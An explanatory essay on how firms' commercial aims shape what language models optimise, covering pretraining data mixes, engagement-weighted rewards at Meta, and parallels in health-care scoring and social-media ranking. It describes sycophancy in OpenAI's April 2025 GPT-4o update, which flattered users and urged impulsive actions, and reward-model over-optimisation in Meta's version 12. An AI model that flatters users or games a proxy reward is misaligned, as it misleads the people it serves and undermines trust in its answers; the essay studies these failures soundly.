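# How Commercial Goals Shape What AI Models Optimise and Which Data They Learn From

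## Where in training does a firm decide what a model will optimise?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and most current coding agents run on such models. What the program writes depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that engineers set through training rather than by hand. During training, software repeatedly runs the model on examples, scores the output and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. The quantity that training raises or lowers is called the objective function. Companies build most of the models in wide use, and they choose both the objective function and the examples.

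A firm decides what a model will optimise piecemeal, over months, as it assembles the text for the first stage, collects example answers, chooses and weights rewards, tests the result, and decides to release it. Commercial aims are hard to find in the mathematics of the first stage but fairly easy to find in some of the later ones.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through a huge body of text and at every point predicts the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The objective function is the next-token loss:

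L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and Σ adds up the results over every position in the text. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss a positive number (or zero, for perfect prediction), and training tries to lower it. Take the sentence "The shop opens at nine", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities (invented here, with natural logarithms):

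| Preceding text | Next token | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | shop | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The shop | opens | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The shop opens | at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The shop opens at | nine | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss for the sentence is 8.99. If a parameter change raises the probability of "nine" to 0.5, the loss falls to 8.29, and training tends to make such changes. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanatory material on language models, gives the loss as an average per predicted token, which makes long and short texts comparable.

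Nothing in the formula refers to customers or revenue. The sentence about the shop adds the same amount to the loss whether it comes from an advertisement or a novel. Developers sometimes alter the formula. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adding an objective of predicting several tokens ahead to improve performance. That objective has no commercial content either. A firm's aims can therefore influence pretraining only through the data and the budget.

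*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of training data can shape a model. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle that published everything about them. Program code made up 137 billion tokens, or about 1.5%, of the raw pool, but 409 billion, or 6.9%, of the training mix, because the team repeated the code about three times over. Web pages on mathematics went from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, while general web text shrank from 8.1 trillion to 4.5 trillion. To find these proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, tested them, and fitted a regression that predicts test results from the mix. They then used the mix with the best predicted average. They had picked the tests to prioritise science, medicine, mathematics and code. The loss function was the ordinary one throughout,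 so the preference for code came from the choice of tests.

The training budget is a more openly economic choice. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a firm that chooses a number of parameters n and a number of training tokens d, then sells t tokens of output. Training costs 6nd/E dollars and answering customers costs 2nt/E dollars, where E is the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys. Increasing n and d lowers the next-token loss, and customers pay more for a model with a lower loss, but with diminishing returns, so some n and d maximise profit. In this account, profit determines how far the firm reduces the loss but doesn't change which loss it trains the model to minimise.

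The theory assumes a monopolist with free data, so it doesn't describe any actual firm's accounts. Under Hao and Merrill's starting assumption about demand, it also implies that current training budgets are larger than profit would justify. Profit would justify them only if willingness to pay rose almost in proportion to quality. Firms may expect that, or something besides profit may drive the spending.

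### Example answers and rewards

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training changes that, and during it the developer begins to define what a good answer is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, explains the steps of post-training unusually plainly.

Engineers begin with supervised fine-tuning, further training on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The loss is normally still the next-token loss, but the firm chooses the requests, the writers, and the standard for "ideal". That standard can already be commercial. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For part of the example set, Meta's engineers took real users' conversations, had models write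 several candidate replies to each, and kept the reply that a scoring model ranked highest if it passed a threshold. The scoring model mainly estimated how engaging a reply was.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI says its signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. It adds that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

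Software can check the answer to a sum, but it has no direct way to check whether a reply is engaging or kind. For such qualities developers train a second model, a reward model, on human judgements. An annotator sees two replies to the same conversation x and picks one. Training then adjusts the reward model r to lower

−log σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores one reply two points above another, σ(2) is about 0.88, so it predicts that annotators would prefer that reply 88% of the time. The mathematics is as neutral as the next-token loss. The aim sits in the instructions to the annotators, and Nie and colleagues had theirs rank replies by how engaging they were.

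A firm trades one aim against another when it sets the weight of each reward. In another Meta project, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed in the weight on a third signal, the predicted chance that a user would tap a heart ("Love") on the reply: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Compared with a weight of 0, a weight of 0.1 raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The team judged that 0.1 gave the better balance.

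Han and colleagues chose hearts because they wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read and associated with users coming back. In a regression on new users, a first-day rate of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't establish that hearts cause people to return, but it does show that Meta's engineers consulted retention, a commercial measure, in choosing what to reward.

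### Tests and the decision to release

Before any user sees a new version, developers run offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The firm chooses the tests and the pass marks. OpenAI rightly calls these evaluations a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for how useful the model is to its users.

The firm then runs A/B tests, in which it randomly gives users one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues report that Meta typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week. Meta measured "engagement breadth", the average share of the measured periods in which a user engaged at all, and "engagement depth", the average amount of engagement among users who did. Of eight versions that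 Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven improved on their baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception, and it illustrates Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Meta's reward model normally scored a successful new version's replies above the old version's in 50% to 65% of comparisons on user conversations. For version 12 the figure was 70.7%, apparently the best result so far, but in the A/B test breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably. One warning was that on conversations from internal testers, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats anything above 65% as a danger sign. Version 12 failed by Meta's own measure, engagement, but the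 test could not show whether more engagement was good for users.

Tests of this sort determine which candidate models are kept without changing their parameters, and the effects of that selection accumulate over fifteen versions. Test results also influence the training method. Nie and colleagues replaced one reinforcement-learning loss with another because the replacement gave better engagement in A/B tests.

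The firm still has to decide whether to release the model, and its measures may conflict. OpenAI released its flattering update based on good A/B test results, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### Objective function, business metric and mission

Public argument about AI companies often confuses three things that the Meta papers distinguish. The objective function is the quantity that training optimises. A business metric, such as daily users or revenue, is how the firm measures its own success. The mission is the firm's stated purpose. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is mostly about mission, and says the company wants to help people with their problems and does not want to hold their attention. The post also mentions a metric, whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which OpenAI treats as a sign of usefulness. Readers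 cannot tell from either statement which rewards OpenAI used in training or how it weighted them.

Firms seldom use a business metric directly as the objective function. Nie and colleagues explain that engagement is not differentiable, meaning that no formula shows which way to adjust each parameter so that more people open the app next week. Han and colleagues add that slow outcomes such as retention are hard even to predict from a single reply. The metric therefore shapes the model indirectly, through the firm's choice of reward signals and of which version to keep.

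Training also differs from instruction. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message, and it does not change the model's parameters. When OpenAI withdrew its update, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the problem quickly, then began restoring the older model the next day, which took about 24 hours. If a chatbot recommends its owner's products, it may be following a system prompt, so the behaviour alone does not show what training rewarded. Training does affect how reliably a model follows such instructions. Across Meta's successive versions, instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

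### Would a developer without revenue have chosen otherwise?

One test of whether money explains a developer's choice is whether the developer would have chosen differently if it had needed no revenue. Nobody can observe what Meta would have done in that case, but non-profit developers offer a rough comparison. Ai2 is the most useful of them. It says it is "not here to make profits", and it publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its models, so outsiders can inspect its choices.

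Several training choices that look commercial need no commercial explanation, because Ai2, a nonprofit, made them too. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple's developers gave code and mathematics extra weight in a late stage of pretraining. Ai2 did much the same with Olmo 3, so the market for coding tools need not be the reason. Ai2 also kept only English web pages, and it tuned one variant to give short, quick answers because it thought typical users wanted them. The heart reaction has no counterpart in Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues trained with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, but not for a user's return the following week.

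One weakness of the comparison is scale. The main training run for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips. Ettinger and colleagues put its cost at $2.75 million, far below the billions that for-profit companies spend on computing each year. When Ai2's chief executive left in 2026, its board chair told the news site GeekWire that "extreme-scale" work on models is "really hard" inside a non-profit. Some differences between Olmo and a commercial model will therefore reflect the developers' budgets rather than their goals.

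When Ai2, a non-profit, makes the same choice as a company, that weakens the commercial explanation for the choice but doesn't refute it, because Ai2 also depends on funders and draws on companies' work. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, is one of the backers of a $152 million Ai2 project, and GeekWire reports that a shift by Ai2's main philanthropic funder towards applied uses of AI contributed to the departure of several senior researchers. Ai2 also adapted OpenAI's tool for splitting text into tokens, screened documents with a Google model, and measures Olmo 3 against models from Google and Alibaba. It has to keep up with what companies' models do if it wants researchers to use Olmo, so it may be adopting choices that companies made for commercial reasons.

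Secrecy is the larger obstacle, because most of the information for the other half of the comparison is missing. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from new questions and new companies in the index, but some firms also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. Downloadable models are of limited help, because none of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

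The remaining evidence is firms' own explanations. Meta's account of why it rewarded hearts is about as direct as such evidence gets, but the company chose what to publish, and Han and colleagues redacted the numbers on the chart that compares their predictions with live results. Meta's score in the transparency index also dropped by 29 points in a year.

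## Why can a model do well on a firm's measure and badly by the people it affects?

Outsiders know more about some older prediction systems than about current language models. In one case, researchers obtained a commercial system's inputs, training target and results together, and in another, journalists obtained a company's internal memos. Both systems did well on the measures their makers had chosen but worked badly for many of the people they affected. For each system, someone had to choose a number to stand for something hard to measure, as language model developers do when they choose a reward signal.

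### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to pick out the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

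The team worked with a large academic hospital and had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The data included each patient's risk score from the software, the insurance claims behind it, later costs, and medical records with diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of the score forward for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input.

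Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to be offered the same help.

This happened because the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. It did this well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But spending depends on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport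 and work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, when two patients are equally ill and one will receive less care, an accurate forecast of cost ranks that patient lower, and a more accurate forecast would do so more reliably.

To see how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models with the same data and method, changing only what each one predicted. The last two columns below show the share of all costs, and of all active chronic conditions, that belonged to the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

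| Trained to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The group selected by the model trained on chronic conditions had nearly twice the share of Black patients as the group selected by the cost model. It also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. Anyone who judged the two models by how well they predicted spending would have preferred the cost model, and the industry used that standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

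The paper's abstract reports a larger rise in the Black share of patients selected, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the team replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It measures the size of the disparity, but the retrained models are a better guide to what a new target would achieve.

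Commercial goals partly explain the choice of cost as the target. One purpose of the programmes was to save money, and insurance claims already recorded cost, whereas health has no single precise measure. But non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools, which suggests that many developers would have chosen the same target out of convenience and a general concern with spending, even without any prospect of profit.

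### Ranking posts by the reactions they provoke

People who post on social media adapt to how a platform ranks posts, whereas patients do not change their illnesses to raise a risk score. This adaptation can widen the gap between the measure and what it stands for.

In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users see first. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and place those higher. Fortune (2018) quoted the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as telling product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

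The company also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, describes a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

Nobody can measure "meaningful" directly, so Facebook used points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how the people were connected. A quarrel earned as much as a friendly conversation of the same length. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes scored 100, while a post with ten likes, ten angry faces and five significant comments scored 210.

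The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Yet many users said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. A political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and it blamed the new ranking. The company's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts amplified angry voices.

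This evidence comes from staff and interested parties, and there is no comparison group. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The documents are stronger evidence of how the company made decisions. In 2020, Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. The manager who presented the idea wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the points-based measure.

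Sometimes a firm can reduce harm to users without reducing their activity. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported for the Washington Post that Facebook gave the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like in 2017. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not cut the weight to zero until September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. Revenue doesn't fully explain the delay, since a staff member attributed the failure of an earlier proposal to caution about treating one emotion differently from another.

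An audit of Twitter, now X, makes the comparison that the Facebook documents lack. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Because the recent tweets came from accounts the users already followed, the comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the choice of whom to follow.

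The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. (A standard deviation measures the ordinary spread between tweets; by convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) They also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, a slight preference, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A firm that measured only time spent would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political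 tweets.

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the problem. When the team re-ranked each user's tweets by these stated preferences, anger fell and the feed became less partisan. But the tweets that dropped out were mostly from the user's opponents or attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. The size of these effects across the whole platform is uncertain, because the team had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

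The long-run effect of such feeds on people is also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between the parties' supporters. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed raised engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. People will disagree about whether this shift in opinion is a harm, but an engagement measure does not record it.

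A platform can sometimes reduce harm without giving up engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings. One moved nuanced and compassionate posts up and toxic ones down, and another added posts from a politically balanced set of news sources. These two reduced hostility between parties by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, without sacrificing engagement. The effects are very small, but they suggest that some of the harm comes from inattention, since a firm that tracks engagement has no particular reason to look for changes that leave it the same.

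### Why the unmeasured part suffers

Economists had already studied a version of this problem in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where they have good measures of output and workers would respond strongly to a bonus. In their explanation, an employee has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus on a measured task may make the employee work harder overall, but it may also draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks.

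Take one measured and one unmeasured task. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let k be the amount of unmeasured effort that the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Starting from a flat wage, a small bonus is worth paying only if

B₁ − kB₂ > 0

If the tasks do not compete for the employee's attention, k is zero and the bonus makes sense. If they compete closely and the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does better with a flat wage, no matter how accurate the measure is.

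Suppose that an employee on a help desk has 50 hours a week to divide between answering calls quickly, which the employer measures, and solving callers' problems properly, which it does not. Suppose also that the result on each task equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so that early hours achieve more than later ones, and that the employer values both results equally. (The numbers are invented.)

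| Hours on speed | Hours on solving problems | Measured result | Unmeasured result | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 49 | 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 7.1 |

Moving time to the measured task raises the total at first, because speed had received too little attention. Beyond 25 hours, each further hour lowers the total. An employee whose pay depends only on speed has no reason to stop there and ends at the bottom row, where the measured result is highest but the total is lower than at the start. Han and colleagues' chatbot fits the same pattern, since it became less helpful as Meta put more weight on hearts.

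*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares setting pay to training AI. People who write contracts and people who design reward functions both have to turn a broad intention into specific terms, and part of that intention is lost. A developer is worse off in one respect, because an employer who distrusts every available measure can pay a flat wage and rely on the employee's conscience, whereas a developer cannot train a model without some score to improve.

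Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete score must lead to a bad result. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an AI system pursues an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each attribute, other things being equal;
- every attribute uses up limited resources, so that at the limit more of one means less of another;
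- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the objective never changes, rewards more of every attribute it mentions, and the system eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

Their first theorem shows that if a system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its score is at its lowest level in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

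That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The second theorem adds the condition that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, often because each attribute has diminishing returns. Under that condition, however low a level of overall value we choose, the system will end up at or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

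Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement quality to 5 each, diversity and well-being can also be 5 each, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. If it raises the two measured attributes as far as it can, to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero and the total drops to 14.1.

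Real firms rarely meet all these assumptions, since they stop well short of the maximum and revise their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that with revision, each step makes things better if the person keeps updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, and the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. Holding the omitted attributes constant also works in theory, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Facebook did revise its formula, but it took three years to stop rewarding anger. The health-care software fits the model less well, because its target was inaccurate for Black patients from the start, before anyone had pushed it to an extreme.

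The theorems don't depend on profit, so a charity that trained a recommender on an incomplete objective would face the same result. Commercial goals affect which attributes enter the objective and how soon the firm acts when the omitted ones deteriorate. A company's accounts record advertising revenue automatically, but its managers learn about a community's well-being only if they pay somebody to find out.

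### When customers can correct the measure

Defenders of the market reasonably reply that a firm that neglects what its customers care about will lose them, whatever its internal scores. A Facebook employee made this point in an internal training video that Hagey and Horwitz quote: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Purchases are also better evidence than opinions in one respect, because buyers have to give something up.

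The reply also counts against the theory. A customer deciding whether to renew a subscription judges the whole product, including attributes the developer left out of the reward. Falling sales can therefore prompt the firm to revise an incomplete objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Revenue may even be a broader measure of quality than any reward signal a developer could write down.

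For this to work, buyers must be able to judge the quality of what they buy, and must be the ones who suffer when it is bad. A programmer who pays for a coding tool roughly meets both conditions, at least for faults that appear soon. If the code doesn't run, the programmer notices, loses an afternoon and may cancel. The Twitter audit also partly supports the market argument. Users could switch to the chronological feed if they disliked the ranked one, and across all topics together they slightly preferred the ranked tweets.

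A product's quality is harder to judge when its faults don't show in ordinary use. A hospital that checked the health-care software against later spending would have found it accurate for Black and White patients alike. Researchers found the disparity only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. A buyer can keep renewing a contract for such a product in good faith, so renewals are not evidence that it finds the sickest patients.

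A model may also harm people other than its buyer. Hospitals and insurers paid for the software, while the harm fell on patients who missed out on extra care. On social media, the paying customers are advertisers. Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling them its users' attention, and *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the platforms' aim as keeping people entertained so that they see more advertising. Users have some power because they can leave, but only against harms bad enough to make them quit. People who neither buy nor use a product don't have this power.

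Engagement is weaker evidence of preference than a purchase, because a click takes almost no effort and people often click without thinking. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the feeds of 715 American users, calls engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. Surveys can mislead too, because people may give answers that flatter them. But when users spend more time on a feed and say they do not want its political posts, time spent is not enough to show which feed serves them better.

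The pressure to change the health-care software's target came from outside the market. After the study appeared in October 2019, New York's regulators demanded in a letter that UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported. The company answered that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". By then Obermeyer and colleagues had taken their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its patient records and found the same bias. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. In this experiment, the new target removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. They hoped to bring such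 improvements into a later version of the product.

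## What happens when users' approval and return visits are used as rewards?

Users' ratings of a chatbot and how soon they come back to it are two easily collected signs of what they like. OpenAI relied on both for a flattering update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company trained the update partly on users' ratings, released it in April 2025 partly because test users came back more often, and withdrew it within days. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two explanations and reporters interviewed dozens of its staff.

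### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI began as a research non-profit and for years judged its work largely by whether its demonstrations impressed people. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

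For that month's update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the new signal combined with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, to weaken the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of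 accuracy or their interests.) Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's explanation doesn't include how much weight each reward signal had, so people outside the company can't tell how much the balance between them changed.

Before the release, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in conversation. Its members thought the model was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language, and they opened an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company didn't test for it before releases, even though Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers therefore had only a few colleagues' impressions to weigh against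 good metrics, and they released HH to all users on 25 April.

Complaints began at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also acknowledged more serious faults, saying that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to go back to the previous version from late March, known internally as GG.

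GG, the restored version, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two explanations, described it as having "more balanced behavior". But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company that ships one model for every purpose can't easily undo changes in how the model treats users without also losing improvements in its abilities.

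*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a later Wall Street Journal report, suggests that thumbs-up ratings were not the only cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. It says that a shift towards users' feedback contributed. The blogger ziyunli, in a post with the same title, quotes further details from the online version. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o did so well with users that engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

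None of these accounts describes OpenAI using return visits as a reward signal during training. OpenAI used the business metric, as Meta did, to help decide which version to release. If OpenAI removed thumbs-up ratings from training but kept the same release test, the test would still favour whichever candidate brought people back most often, whatever their reasons for returning.

### How much weight is too much?

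A small change in the weights can be enough to tip training towards flattery. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) If the developer puts a weight w on approval, the total reward is

(1 − w) × primary reward + w × approval

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
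|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The frank answer scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward and 0.5 lower on approval. If approval has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward when 0.5w exceeds 0.2(1 − w), which happens when w is above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Training makes flattery more likely above that weight and frankness more likely below it.

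In this way, changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. If approval starts with a weight of 0.1 and two changes each add 0.1, the frank answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone, so each change passes. Together they raise the weight to 0.3, and the flattering answer scores higher.

The threshold varies from one conversation to the next. If someone asks for a sum and can check the result, a wrong answer scores lower on both measures, so no weight can make it win. If someone badly wants reassurance and would give the frank answer only 0.1 for approval, the threshold falls to 0.2. As a developer raises the weight, the reward therefore starts to favour the reassuring answer first in conversations where users most want to hear that they are right. Across millions of conversations, the change would look gradual, as it did in Meta's experiment with hearts.

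### What people approve of

Sycophancy in AI assistants predates rewards based on users' ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues (2023), tested five assistants on tasks with free-form answers. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the team looked for replies that matched the user's views, gave way to the user's claims about facts, or repeated the user's mistakes. The assistants gave such replies, and the human preferences that developers used for training seemed to be one cause, since people tend to favour replies that support their own opinions.

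Developers at that time mostly bought those judgements from paid annotators, who had no stake in the conversation. A laboratory without revenue that trained on human preferences would have had the same problem. Preferences also may not be the main cause. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that some of the behaviour may come from pretraining, because people flatter each other in the text that models learn from. Commercial aims better explain where the judgements now come from. Users' ratings are free, arrive in enormous numbers and reflect what customers enjoy.

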